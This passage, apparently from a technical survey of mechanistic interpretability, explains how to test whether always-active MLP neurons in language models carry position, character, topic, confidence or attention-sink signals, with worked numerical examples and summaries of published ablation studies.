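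The character-count subspace is active on nearly every token, though the study did not examine individual MLP neurons. A linear, always-active neuron whose input weights point partly into this subspace would vary with the count throughout the text, yet its S for distance from the start would be close to zero, so a test for token position could miss it. S should therefore be computed again with tokens grouped by characters since the last line break. If all lines have the same width k, the remaining room is always k minus the count, so the two quantities explain the same share of variance. Wrapping the same prose at several widths separates them. The study's early probes made little progress because they targeted quantities that the model does not represent cleanly, such as a mixture of token position and line width.

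### Controls

A high S is still only a correlation, and changing the text is the best way to test it. Each account predicts a different result:

| Change to the text | Neuron tracks tokens since the start | Neuron tracks characters since the line break | Neuron responds to the current token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the tokens | Same profile | Resets wherever the line breaks end up | Follows the tokens |
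| Repeat one token | Still changes | Keeps counting, with no line break to reset it | Constant |
| Insert filler after the start token | Shifts by the filler's length | Same, if the filler ends with a line break | Same |
| Change the domain | Same profile | Same dependence on the count | Average changes |

Shuffling a text keeps its vocabulary but destroys its grammar and most of its structure. A topic neuron may still fire on the shuffled text because the words that indicate the topic remain, so shuffling alone can't separate topic from position. Ruscio and colleagues went further and used random tokens. In Llama-3.2-1B, the extra variance due to absolute position was 0.011 to 0.013 on random tokens and 0.012 on natural text, so the effect they measured does not depend on content.

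Repeating one token removes all variation in content, but it can also remove the position signal. This happens in models with rotary encodings or no position encodings when the input has no start token. In the first layer, each attention head averages identical vectors, so its output is the same at every position whatever the attention weights. The residual stream is therefore the same at every position after the first layer, and the same argument applies to every later layer. No neuron's activation can vary with position, so the test needs a start token in these models. GPT-2 and OPT don't have this problem because they add a different vector at each position. Even with a start token, an always-active neuron may switch off for another reason, since highly repetitive text removed most of the average vector that Tuomi measured in Phi-2.

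Adding filler gives the most direct comparison because the same passage appears at two positions. If 100 tokens of filler move a word from position 20 to 120, a position neuron's activation on that word should change by m(120) − m(20). The filler should go after the start token, because moving the start token would change much more than the word's position. When Ruscio and colleagues moved it to position 8 in Llama-3.2-1B, the attention it normally attracts moved with it. The content of the filler can also have an effect, as "@@" shows, so several kinds are worth trying. In a rotary model, moving a word from position 500 to 600 may change almost nothing, even for a neuron that responds strongly to position near the start.

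Voita and colleagues varied the domain in their original procedure, and the clearest position neurons had the same pattern in encyclopedia text, mathematics and code. If a dense neuron carries only position, its m(t) curves from different domains should coincide. If the curves have the same shape but different heights, the neuron carries information about both position and domain.

Finally, one can run the model on texts longer than those in training. GPT-2 and OPT would have to be modified first, because they have no vectors for positions beyond 1,024 and 2,048 respectively. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) compares learned and rotary encodings in a one-layer model that has to retrieve the token a fixed number of steps back, and tests it on longer sequences than it was trained on. It argues that attention based on relative positions carries over to new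 lengths, while attention based on absolute positions does not. If a dense neuron in a rotary model carries a signal of the 1/t kind, that signal should continue to flatten. A sudden change beyond the training length would be harder to interpret, because the whole model is outside the conditions it was trained for.

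## Testing for a character, token or topic feature

A neuron can fire on every token and still carry a specific feature in how strongly it fires, as the invented neuron C does. To test for such a feature, we can group the tokens by character, word or topic and compute the share of variance explained, as we did for position.

### The variance-reduction score

In the two-group version that Gurnee and colleagues used, each token gets a label y, which is 1 if the token has some property and 0 if it doesn't. If β is the share of tokens labelled 1 and v is the neuron's activation, the score is

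1 − [(1 − β) Var(v | y = 0) + β Var(v | y = 1)] / Var(v)

The expression in square brackets is the variance that remains within the groups.

Suppose 10% of the characters in a text are "e", and a neuron's activation averages 3.0 on "e" and 2.0 elsewhere, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each group. The variance within groups is 0.1² = 0.01. The gap of 1.0 between the averages adds 0.1 × 0.9 × 1.0² = 0.09, for a total of 0.10. The score is 1 − 0.01/0.10 = 0.90, so whether a character is "e" explains 90% of the variance.

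The same neuron also supplies a constant. Its mean activation is 2.1, and the square of that mean is 98% of its average squared activation (4.41 of 4.51). Both descriptions are true because the neuron adds about 2.0 w_out on every character and another 1.0 w_out on "e". We could move 2.0 w_out into the bias term and keep a neuron that is close to 1 on "e" and close to 0 elsewhere.

The score depends on how common the character is. Here is the same gap of 1.0, with the same standard deviation of 0.1, for three invented frequencies:

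| Share of characters | Variance between groups | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09 | 90% |
| 1.5% | 0.015 | 60% |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 9% |

The averages are ten standard deviations apart in all three rows, so the neuron separates the character from the rest equally well in each. A low score for a rare character is therefore weak evidence against a feature, and reporting the gap in standard deviations as well helps.

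A label can also be too narrow. Suppose vowels make up 38% of the text, and the neuron averages 3.0 on each vowel and 2.0 on everything else. The label "e" then explains 17% of the variance, while "vowel" explains 96%. Someone who tested only "e" would find a modest effect and miss that the neuron responds to all vowels. Plotting the average activation for every character first makes this mistake less likely.

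Gurnee and colleagues ran several hundred such tests, with labels based on spelling, grammar and other properties. With that many labels, at least one will seem to fit a neuron by chance in a small sample. The best of 500 irrelevant labels would explain about 1% of the variance in the neuron's activation across 1,000 independent tokens. The problem is worse for topics, because the effective sample size is closer to the number of texts than to the number of tokens. Choosing the label on half of the texts and scoring it on the other half solves both problems.

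The score compares only averages. A neuron that took the values 1.0 and 3.0 equally often on "e", and 2.0 on everything else, would score zero, even though you could always tell from its activation whether the character was "e". *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025) avoids this problem by comparing whole distributions of activations. In its tests, which included a Gemma model, a neuron's activations for each concept were roughly Gaussian, and the distributions for different concepts ranged from heavily overlapping to clearly separate. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) reports a similar pattern, with the least overlap in the neurons most relevant to the concepts. If the distributions are usually this simple, averages and standard deviations capture most of the difference between concepts.

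### Neurons that recur across training runs

Gurnee and colleagues focused their tests on neurons that reappear when the same architecture is trained again, because they expected these to be easier to interpret. They ran 100 million tokens of text through five GPT-2 medium models trained from different random starting weights. For each neuron in one model, they found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the other four and averaged the four correlations.

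The best match among 98,304 candidates will look fairly good even by chance. The researchers therefore repeated the search after randomly mixing the activations within each layer, and subtracted the resulting correlation from the original one. They counted a neuron as shared if this difference, the excess correlation, was above 0.5. Only 1,253 neurons (about 1.3%) passed. The share was similar in Pythia-160M (1.26%) but higher in GPT-2 small (4.16%).

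Adding a constant to a neuron's activations doesn't change its correlation with other neurons, so this method could have found dense neurons with clear features. For example, our neuron at 3.0 on "e" and 2.0 elsewhere would have a correlation of 0.9 with an equally noisy neuron at 1.0 on "e" and 0 elsewhere. But the shared neurons typically had a large negative input bias and fired less often than others in their layer, with occasional strong peaks. In these models, the neurons with the clearest features seem to be mostly ones that are usually off, although dense neurons could still carry features in mixtures, as they could with position.

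Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, tracked shared neurons in five GPT-2 small models during training. Shared neurons made up 4.74% of all neurons after 100,000 steps and 5.71% after 300,000, and over 80% of them were still shared at the later checkpoints. These percentages depend heavily on the threshold used, with final shares of 11.33% at 0.4 and 2.41% at 0.6.

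Zeroing all the shared neurons changed the predictions substantially, while Nandan and colleagues report that zeroing all the others changed them very little. If so, the model predicts almost the same thing without about 94% of its MLP neurons, probably including most of the dense ones. This is surprising enough that someone should repeat the experiment before using it as evidence that dense neurons are unimportant.

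### Letters, words and topics

Unigram neurons are the most common family among the shared neurons. They fire almost only when the current token is a particular word or part of a word. Most are in the first two layers, and many have near-duplicates. The duplicates sometimes differ in whether they respond to a string as a whole word, at the start of a longer word or in the middle of one. A test for "on" should therefore treat these cases separately, along with versions with a capital letter or a leading space.

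Alphabet neurons, a subclass of unigram neurons, activate most strongly on a single-letter token and less strongly on tokens that begin with that letter. Gurnee and colleagues found shared alphabet neurons for 18 of the 26 English letters. These neurons show that activation strength can distinguish related inputs, but they don't establish that a dense neuron can carry a letter feature, because shared neurons mostly fire rarely. No one seems to have published a search for alphabet neurons in models from 2025 or 2026.

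Some neurons respond to the previous token instead, for example to whether it contained a comma. Gurnee and colleagues found these by shifting the labels by one token, and most were in layers 4 to 6 of 24. The same shift is worth trying when testing a dense neuron, particularly if the tokens are single characters. Since "u" nearly always follows "q" in English, a neuron that responds to a preceding "q" will also have a higher average activation on "u".

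Other shared neurons respond to topics or kinds of text. One is active in medical abstracts, and three others respond most strongly to places in Canada, Japan and Latin America. For these tests, Gurnee and colleagues labeled each text with its source and a topic model's output, so they could only find topics that these labels captured.

The token detectors that Voita and colleagues found in OPT are much narrower than a dense neuron could be. A detector covers between one and five tokens, meaning that it fires at least 95% of the time each one is present, and these tokens must account for at least 95% of its activations. The 66-billion-parameter model has 5,351 such neurons, and most detect variants of one word, such as "title", "titles" and "Title". The detectors in each layer cover at most about 1,500 tokens, but the layers mostly cover different ones, so together they cover more than 10,000.

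A neuron that fires on all ordinary text can't meet this definition. Our "e" neuron fires every time "e" appears, but "e" accounts for only 10% of its activations. The count of token detectors therefore doesn't show how many OPT neurons distinguish tokens by how strongly they fire, just as the OPT position search missed graded position signals.

### Which tokens a neuron raises and lowers

The labels so far describe a neuron's input, but a neuron also affects the model's prediction of the next token. The model multiplies the final residual stream vector by the unembedding matrix W_U to get a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and these logits determine the probabilities. The product W_U w_out, where w_out is the neuron's output weight vector, has one entry per token. Each entry approximates how much one unit of the neuron's activation directly adds to that token's logit, ignoring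 later layers and the final normalisation.

Suppose our "e" neuron's entry for "r" is 0.5. The neuron then adds 1.5 to the logit of "r" after an "e" and 1.0 after any other character. The constant 1.0 makes "r" more likely everywhere, which a bias could also do. The extra 0.5 after "e" multiplies the odds of "r" by 1.65, relative to a character whose entry is zero. The useful part is that "r" becomes more likely after "e" than after other characters. We would leave this out if we called it an "e" neuron based only on its inputs, or an "r" neuron based only on its outputs.

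A neuron can suppress the token it fires on, so its inputs alone can suggest the opposite of its effect. One OPT neuron that fires on "weather" and its variants promotes "patterns" and "conditions", which often follow, but suppresses "weather" itself. Voita and colleagues found that the updates of over 80% of token detectors point away from the tokens that trigger them. Their explanation is that the residual stream starts out representing the current token and must end up representing the next one, so these neurons remove information that is no longer needed.

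A neuron's effect on the output can be just as misleading about when it fires. In GPT-2 medium, some neurons lower the logits of years but fire much more often when the next token is a year. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these neurons are active when a year is plausible but not certain, and that they keep the model from being overconfident.

In GPT-2 and in Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, neurons that clearly raise or lower a coherent set of tokens become common only after about the middle of the network. Most of the known dense neurons are in the first quarter, and later layers can change what their outputs mean. GPT-2 also uses the same vectors to represent input tokens and to score output tokens, so a dense neuron with opposed input and output weights whose activation rises on "e" will tend to lower the score of "e" as the next character. The neuron could be weakening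 the representation of the current character rather than predicting the next one.

Some neurons affect most of the vocabulary. One in GPT-2 medium raises tokens that begin with a space and lowers those that don't. If such a neuron were always active, the constant part of its output would make the model more likely to start a new word everywhere, and only its variation would depend on the context. (Some sparse autoencoder latents raise all the tokens that begin with one letter.)

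It is more reliable to examine a neuron's activations and its effects on output tokens together. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) examines neurons in the Pythia models that always activate on punctuation at the end of a sentence. These neurons raise the logits of most capitalised tokens, especially words like "Finally" and "However", and lower those of most lowercase tokens. Exceptions such as "amazon" and "wordpress" suggest that the neurons also help to complete web addresses, where a full stop doesn't end a sentence.

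### What the strongest examples leave out

People often interpret a neuron by looking at the 20 or so inputs that activate it most. For a dense neuron, these are a tiny and unrepresentative part of what it responds to. Suppose our "e" neuron also averages 5.0 on "@", which makes up 0.3% of the characters. In a sample of 10,000 characters, "@" would appear about 30 times and fill the top 20. Yet "@" explains only 20% of the variance, compared with 70% for "e".

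Real neurons show the same problem. For one neuron in Pythia-70M, 16 of the 20 strongest activations across 10 billion tokens were on the letters "he" in German words beginning with "Schönhe". Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues found that its other activations were on many unrelated phrases, including "prime factors".

The top examples also depend on the dataset. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) describes a unit in BERT's final layer whose strongest examples in one dataset were about the meanings of song titles. In other data, they showed different patterns instead, such as historical events. According to a survey, *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023), annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per unit across four datasets. These units are entries of the model's output vector, not MLP neurons, but they also have a value on every token,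 so the warning applies well to dense neurons.

Examining only a neuron's highest activations can miss unrelated concepts that it responds to at lower activations. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) studied 128 units in image models and found that about 85% responded to unrelated concepts somewhere in their activation range. Earlier work that considered only the highest activations put the share at 31%. Both figures depend on people's judgment of which concepts are related.

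For a dense neuron, it makes sense to sample examples from the bottom, middle and top of its activation range, and to average its activation for each token in the vocabulary. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues found neurons that seemed to respond to the names of athletes in particular sports, but the averages showed that most responded to the sport in general. The apparent ice hockey neuron turned out to be more of a Canada neuron.

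Even a very accurate label can leave most of a neuron's strong activations unexplained. Suppose a neuron is high on 95% of the tokens in titles and on only 1% of other tokens. If titles make up 0.5% of the text, they account for 32% of the high activations. One neuron in the 2023 study identified the titles of scientific papers almost perfectly in a test set, but these titles accounted for less than half of its activations. Most of the others were on section headings, which were too rare among the comparison tokens to affect the score.

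### When characters and positions coincide

Some characters are much more common at certain positions, so a position neuron can look like a character neuron. Suppose that one character in ten is the first on its line, and that 80% of first characters are capitals, compared with 2% of other characters. A neuron that fires at one constant level on first characters and at a lower constant level on all others doesn't respond to capitals, but the label "capital" still explains 62% of its variance. Likewise, the label "first on its line" would explain 62% of the variance of a neuron that responds only to capitals.

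To distinguish a capital-letter neuron from a position neuron, we can subtract the neuron's average activation at each position before computing the score for capitals. A capital-letter neuron's activation will still differ between capitals and other characters at the same position, while a position neuron's will not. We can also check by changing the text, as in the position tests.

### When all the text is of one kind

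A neuron for French or for computer code will look always active if the sample contains nothing else. Consider an invented neuron that averages 2.0 on French text, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and is at zero on all other text:

| Sample | Firing frequency | Mean | Variance | Score for "French" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French only | 1 | 2.0 | 0.04 | undefined |
| Nine languages in equal parts | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 99% |
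| Eight languages without French | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |

A neuron that fires at about 2.0 on every French token and stays silent on English text looks like a bias in a French sample, a language neuron in a mixed sample and a dead neuron in an English sample. Mean ablation on the French sample wouldn't show that the neuron isn't a bias, because it would barely change the activation. But if we then moved 2.0 w_out, the neuron's average output on French, into the bias term, the model would receive a signal for French on every English text.

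Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues found a neuron in Pythia-70M that detects French. They took 28,084 passages of 512 tokens from European Parliament proceedings in nine languages. The passages started at random points so the openings of documents wouldn't reveal the country. They averaged each neuron's activation over each passage, then looked for single neurons that best separated one language from the others.

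An average over a passage can't show whether a neuron fires on all French tokens or only on some. A neuron with an activation of 2.0 on every token has the same average as one with 8.0 on a quarter of the tokens and 0 on the rest. The activation on every token was therefore recorded as well, and the same tokens were compared in different contexts. This comparison is also useful for code. In Pythia-1B, one neuron activates on the keyword "return" only in Go programs.

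They also fixed the French neuron at zero on all tokens, which raised the loss on French text by an average of 8% and left other languages nearly unaffected. Zero ablation is reasonable here because zero is close to the neuron's normal value on other languages. In Pythia-6.9B, which has about 43 times as many neurons, ablating one language neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%. Presumably, other neurons in the larger model carry some of the same information.

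"French" is still only an approximate description. The neuron also fires on French names and words strongly associated with France when they appear in other languages, and many of the code neurons don't fire in code comments. The search used only passages from parliamentary proceedings, so on its own it couldn't distinguish a neuron for French from one for formal political French. A mixed sample has to vary the style and subject within each language too.

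Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, found topic-sensitive neurons in the first layer of GPT-2 small without needing a sample that contains the topics. Six of the layer's 12 attention heads spread their attention widely over the preceding text. In these heads, the weight on an earlier token is approximately a factor for its position times a factor for its content, divided by the sum of these products over all tokens. That sum depends on the whole text, but it averages over so many tokens that it is fairly similar across ordinary texts. Gibson therefore took its value from a single "calibration text".

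With the sum fixed, the weights determine how much any earlier token adds to a neuron's pre-activation. The combined effect of the surrounding text is approximately

p₁ C(x₁) + p₂ C(x₂) + …

where pᵢ is the weight for position i and C(xᵢ) is the contribution of the token there. Sorting the vocabulary by C shows which words push the neuron up and which push it down. To find context-sensitive neurons, Gibson looked for those with at least 20 tokens whose contributions were large in either direction.

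Neuron 704 distinguishes Commonwealth English from American English. Words such as "favour", "centre" and "London" raise its value, while "favor", "center" and "Texas" lower it. It was not active on the calibration text, so recording activations on that text would have missed it. Other neurons respond to astronomy, religion and code.

Gibson checked the approximation by comparing it with the six heads' actual contributions on 1,000 web texts. The median correlation was 0.95, and the median unexplained variance was 14%. The approximation is less accurate for texts with an unusual number of common words such as "the" and "of". It also consistently underestimated the heads' contribution on the Bible for a neuron that responds to religious text.

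Gibson did not select neurons by firing frequency, so it is unclear whether any of these are dense. But the method would suit dense first-layer neurons well, because if a neuron never switches off, words that push it up or down both change its output. A long list of strong contributions would show that a neuron isn't constant, even if it barely varied in the available sample.

The method has been thoroughly tested only on this one model, with the current token fixed as "the" and its position fixed in the middle of the context. It also relies on separating position from content, which is much harder in models with rotary encodings. For most newer models, a varied sample is still the main protection against mistaking a topic neuron for a bias.

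## Effects on the model's confidence and attention

A neuron that favours no particular token can still change the model's predictions. It can make the distribution over next tokens flatter or sharper, or change how much a later attention head contributes. Looking at which tokens the neuron's output weights raise or lower doesn't reveal either effect. Checking only the model's top prediction also misses a change in confidence, because the most likely token can stay the same while its probability falls.

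### How a neuron flattens the distribution

Between the last MLP block and the logits is a final normalisation step, which divides the residual stream vector by a scale proportional to its length. Let r be that vector, with d entries that average zero. Ignoring learned scales, the logits are

W_U r × √d / ‖r‖

Suppose a neuron adds a vector perpendicular to r that the unembedding matrix W_U maps almost to zero. The product W_U r then hardly changes, but the length of the stream grows, so every logit shrinks by the same factor. If r has a length of 30 and the neuron adds a vector of length 40, the new length is √(30² + 40²) = 50, and every logit falls to 60% of its former value. Here is the result for an invented vocabulary of three tokens:

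| Token | Logit | Probability | Loss if correct | Logit after | Probability after | Loss if correct, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 4 | 86.7% | 0.14 | 2.4 | 71.8% | 0.33 |
| Y | 2 | 11.7% | 2.14 | 1.2 | 21.6% | 1.53 |
| Z | 0 | 1.6% | 4.14 | 0 | 6.5% | 2.73 |

The ranking of the tokens stays the same, so X is still the top prediction. But the entropy, a measure of how spread out the distribution is, rises from 0.44 to 0.75 nats. The model's loss is slightly higher when X is correct and much lower when Z is. To detect this kind of neuron, we have to measure the entropy, the loss or the divergence between the full distributions.

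The constant part of the neuron's output affects how well it can control the model's confidence. Suppose the rest of the residual stream has a length of 30. If the component along w_out ranges from −10 to 10, the total length only ranges from 30 to 31.6. If the component ranges from 30 to 50, the total length ranges from 42.4 to 58.3, so the neuron can noticeably sharpen the distribution as well as flatten it. A dense neuron with a high average activation could therefore control confidence better than one that averages zero. The constant could also come from b_out, because the model adds that bias before the final normalisation.

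### Entropy neurons in trained models

Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron of this kind while examining the neurons with the largest weights. Weight decay makes large weights costly, so they expected these neurons to be important. Most turned out to respond to the start token. But neuron 945 in the last layer of GPT-2 medium, which had the 15th largest weights, had the least varied effect on the logits of any neuron in the model. (Variation matters here because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities.)

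They fixed the activation of neuron 945, and of 20 randomly chosen neurons from the last two layers, at various values. Raising neuron 945's activation greatly increased the normalisation scale and the entropy, while the rank of the correct token mostly stayed the same. They called it an entropy neuron. Neuron 2882, in the previous layer, has nearly opposite output weights (cosine similarity −0.886), and raising its activation lowers the entropy.

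In some cases, raising neuron 945's activation also lowered the entropy, possibly because the stream already had a negative component along the neuron's output weights, so a small positive contribution would shorten the vector.

Fixing a neuron at chosen values shows what it can do, but not what it does on ordinary text. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, used mean ablation instead, which removes only the variation. They ran each ablation in two ways. When the model recalculated the normalisation scale afterwards, the average absolute change in loss was the total effect, TE. When they froze the scale at its original value, the change was the direct effect, DE. The share of the effect that depends on the scale is then roughly

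1 − DE / TE

If an ablation changed the loss by 0.010 with a free scale and by 0.002 with a frozen one, the share of the effect that passes through the scale would be 80%. This split is approximate because the effect through the scale can oppose the rest of the effect, and the share is negative for some neurons.

On 25,600 tokens of web text, freezing the scale made no significant difference for 100 random neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 small. For six selected entropy neurons, it removed a substantial part of the effect, and in some cases most of it. Freezing the scale removed about 80% of the effect for entropy neurons in GPT-2 small, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30% to 40% in Pythia and Gemma 2B, so most of the effect in those two families doesn't depend on the scale.

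In GPT-2 small, W_U maps 768 dimensions to 50,257 logits, yet a large vector in the stream can barely change those logits directly. To find out why, Stolfo and colleagues split the stream into 768 perpendicular directions and ranked them by how strongly W_U amplifies each one. The amplification drops to almost zero at around the 755th direction. Training has left the remaining dozen or so directions, about 1.6% of the total, with almost no direct effect on the logits. The paper calls these directions an effective null space, and the entropy neurons write almost entirely into them.

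Dropout, a training method that randomly sets entries to zero, may encourage this. Of two otherwise identical Pythia-160M models, the one trained with dropout had weaker amplification overall, and the difference was largest in the ten or so weakest directions.

### When entropy neurons fire

The effects under mean ablation show that the six neurons in GPT-2 small do more than add a constant bias to the residual stream. Earlier researchers had speculated that neurons like these add such a bias.

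The strongest of the six, neuron 2378, works as a hedge. When Stolfo and colleagues capped its activation at the mean, the loss fell slightly on tokens that the model had predicted correctly, but rose on tokens where the model had been confident and wrong. In a text about skin peeling, for example, the model confidently but wrongly predicted "otherapy" after "Mes". The neuron was active there and reduced the loss.

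Repeated text shows how much neuron 2378's activity depends on context. The researchers repeated 100-token passages so that the second copy of each was easy to predict. When they limited the neuron to its average activation from the first copy, the entropy on the second copy fell by up to 70%. In natural text with repeated six-token sequences, it fell by up to 20%.

Neither study reports how often entropy neurons fire, but few of them are likely to be dense. One of the six, neuron 2870, fires strongly only on the first few tokens of a repeated passage, so its activation is far from constant. Entropy neurons are also in the last layers, whereas most dense neurons in GPT-2 are in the first quarter of the layers.

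The models in both studies date from 2024 or earlier, as do those in a later follow-up, *Distributed Specialization* (2025). In it, Liu, Wang and Li applied mean ablation to last-layer neurons in GPT-2 and Pythia and measured the change in loss on rare tokens. About 1% of the neurons had a much larger effect than the rest of the ranking would predict. No such group appeared for more common tokens, so an average over all text could understate what these neurons do. It would be useful to know how many of them are entropy neurons.

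### Token-frequency neurons

A model can also hedge by relying more on how common each token is overall. In Pythia-410M, whose training text is public, Stolfo and colleagues found that less confident predictions tend to be closer to the overall token frequencies. The correlation between entropy and distance from those frequencies was −0.63.

Let pᵢ be the share of the training text that token i makes up, and let v be the vector with entries

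vᵢ = log pᵢ − (the average of log p over the vocabulary)

If the logits were exactly v, the model would predict every token i at its overall frequency pᵢ. Adding s times v to other logits multiplies each token's probability by pᵢ to the power s, apart from a common factor. Suppose one token makes up 5% of the text and another 0.0005%, a ratio of 10,000. With s = 0.1, the odds of the common token relative to the rare one rise by a factor of 10,000^0.1 ≈ 2.5. With s = −0.1, they fall to about 40% of their previous value.

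An output bias adds a learned constant to each token's logit, so it could apply the same s at every position. A token-frequency neuron applies an s proportional to its activation. An output bias could therefore replace the neuron's average effect, but not its variation across positions. The replacement would be approximate because the final normalisation comes between the neuron and the logits.

To find such neurons, Stolfo and colleagues mean-ablated each neuron in the last layer and then restored the logits' original component along v. If the loss returned most of the way to its original value, the neuron worked mainly through token frequencies. In GPT-2 small and Pythia-1B, v accounted for about 60% of some neurons' effect.

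The sign of a neuron's output weights can be misleading about its effect on the predictions. Neuron 417 in the last layer of Pythia-410M has weights that suppress common tokens and promote rare ones, yet it moves the predictions closer to the overall token frequencies. According to the paper, this is because the model predicts common tokens too often on average.

The neuron's effect on confidence also depends on the text. It raised the entropy on correct predictions in ordinary text. Limiting its activation in the second copy of repeated passages raised the entropy, so the extra activation there must have lowered it.

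The paper gives no firing frequencies for these neurons either, but four of the six it tracked in Pythia-410M became substantially more active on repeated text, so they aren't constant. These neurons also seem less important in some models than in others. In GPT-2 small, ablating entropy neurons changed the distance from the overall frequencies more than ablating token-frequency neurons did.

### Neurons that switch attention heads off

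Some neurons affect the predictions indirectly, by changing where a later attention head attends. Because a head's attention weights sum to 1, it has to attend to something even if no token is relevant. In many models, heads put much of this weight on the first token, which is then called an attention sink. With p as the weight on the first token, v₁ again as its vector and v̄ as the weighted average of the others, the head's output is

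p v₁ + (1 − p) v̄

Gurnee and colleagues found that, for the median head in GPT-2 medium, the average vector for other tokens was 19.4 times as long as the first token's. A head that attends almost entirely to the first token therefore adds very little to the model's computation. If the head's attention to the first token rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the contribution of the other tokens falls to a fifth of what it was, while their weights relative to each other stay the same.

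A neuron in an earlier layer can change p, the share of a head's attention that goes to the first token, by changing the head's query at the current token. Raising the first token's attention score by δ multiplies the odds p/(1 − p) by e^δ, so an increase of 2.2 raises p from 0.5 to 0.9. To find neurons that might do this, Gurnee and colleagues calculated how strongly each neuron's output weights push a head's query towards the first token's key.

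They then tested neuron 3594 in layer 4, which had the highest score in its layer for head 0 of layer 5. They used path ablation, which removes the neuron's contribution from this head's input and leaves the rest of the model's computation unchanged. On tokens where the neuron had been active, the ablation made the head attend less to the first token and made its output vector longer, so the neuron normally helps to switch the head off. They used only tokens from the second half of the context, so the results aren't peculiar to short texts.

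Because this is a form of zero ablation, it doesn't show whether the neuron responds to context. A neuron with constant activation would also keep the head's output low, and in GPT-2 a bias on the head's query could have the same effect. Replacing the neuron's contribution with its average would show whether the effect depends on how the activation varies with context. The study doesn't report how often the neuron fires, but layer 4 of 24 is in the part of the network where GPT-2's dense neurons are most common, so the test would be worth running.

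Researchers can also effectively switch off an attention head by forcing it to attend only to the first token. Stolfo and colleagues did this to the head in GPT-2 small that was best at continuing repeated text, and entropy neuron 2378's average activation in the second copy fell from about 9 to about 4. When they instead replaced the head's output with its average over repeated text, the activation fell only to about 8. The neuron seems to respond mainly to a general signal that the text is repeating, and much less to the particular tokens.

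### Massive activations

Attention sinks often have a few very large entries in their residual stream vectors. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* calls an entry a massive activation if its absolute value is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. In Llama 2 7B, the largest is about 2,600 and the median is 0.2. A short text has at most four massive activations among about 40,000 entries. They occur in the same two entries of the vector, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. In Llama 2 13B, they occur only at the first token.

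These values are nearly independent of the input. Across 100 texts, the largest averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141 in the 7B model, and −1,278 with a standard deviation of 15 in the 13B model. The researchers then set the massive activations to zero or to their averages in the layer where they first appear:

| Intervention | Llama 2 7B, perplexity | Llama 2 7B, accuracy | Llama 2 13B, perplexity | Llama 2 13B, accuracy |
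|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to the mean | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

The perplexities are for encyclopedia text, and the accuracies are averages over five question-answering and reasoning tests. Setting the same number of medium-sized entries to zero did no harm. Massive activations are about as bias-like as possible, judging by the comparison of zero and mean ablation.

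Normalisation explains most of why removing variation with a standard deviation of 141 makes no difference, even though a typical entry is only 0.2. The two largest entries in the 7B model, 2,557 and −1,507, almost completely determine the vector's length. After normalisation they become about 55 and −33, while a typical entry becomes 0.004. If both large entries grew by 5%, the normalised vector would barely change.

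A bias-like dense neuron adds its constant at every token. A massive activation is present at only one or a few tokens, but attention carries its constant to the others. Many heads attend strongly to the token with the massive activation, called the sink, and the vector they copy from it is nearly the same for every later token and every text. A search for units that are large on most tokens would miss massive activations, since one token in a 4,096-token text is about 0.02% of the sample.

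Averaging the largest entry in Llama 2 13B over all tokens of such texts would also give the wrong answer. The first token would contribute only −1,278/4,096 ≈ −0.3 to the mean. Setting the entry to this mean would be almost the same as setting it to zero, and we would wrongly conclude that the variation mattered. The researchers avoided this by averaging over texts only at the positions where the massive activations occur.

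The neurons that create massive activations can make firing frequency misleading as well. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced the values in Llama 2 7B to the MLP block of the second layer. It contains gated neurons whose gate and input weights are nearly parallel and whose output weights have unusually large entries. If the two sets of input weights are identical and g is their product with the input, the activation is

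Swish(g) × g = g² / (1 + e^(−g))

This is positive whenever g isn't zero. At g = 20 it is 400, while at g = 0.2 and g = −0.2 it is about 0.02. If we counted every activation above zero as firing, such a neuron would have a firing frequency of 1, even though it has a large effect only at the sink.

The first token triggers these neurons because it can attend only to itself, so each attention block applies the same linear map to it in every text. In the seven Llama and Qwen models that Sun and colleagues tested, over 98% of the tokens in the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first. Newer models also have these activations. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that they emerge in a single layer of Qwen3-4B, even though this model has no special start token. They then keep nearly the same direction whatever the input.

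### Do sinks supply a constant or a gate?

There are two main explanations of why models develop this arrangement. One, from *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, is that attention lacks a constant term. The evidence is the GPT-2 experiment mentioned earlier, in which massive activations did not form once each head had a learned key k′ and value v′:

softmax(Q [Kᵀ k′] / √d) [V; v′]

Here Q, K and V contain the text's queries, keys and values, and d is the size of a head's key. The extra pair behaves like one more token that is always available and never changes. Most attention went to k′, so the model still had a sink but no longer needed to build one from the text. Unlike the extra pair, a learned sink token at the start of the text did not prevent massive activations. Both models matched an ordinary GPT-2's validation score of 3.04, which the paper calls perplexity but is probably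 the loss in nats.

Three simpler additions did not prevent massive activations. One was a key and value fixed at zero, which can receive attention but adds nothing to the output. Another was an ordinary bias, a constant added to the head's output. The third was an extra entry in each query and key. Since the ordinary bias failed, the results suggest that the model needed more than a constant. However, the tests used small GPT-2 models trained on only about 2 billion tokens.

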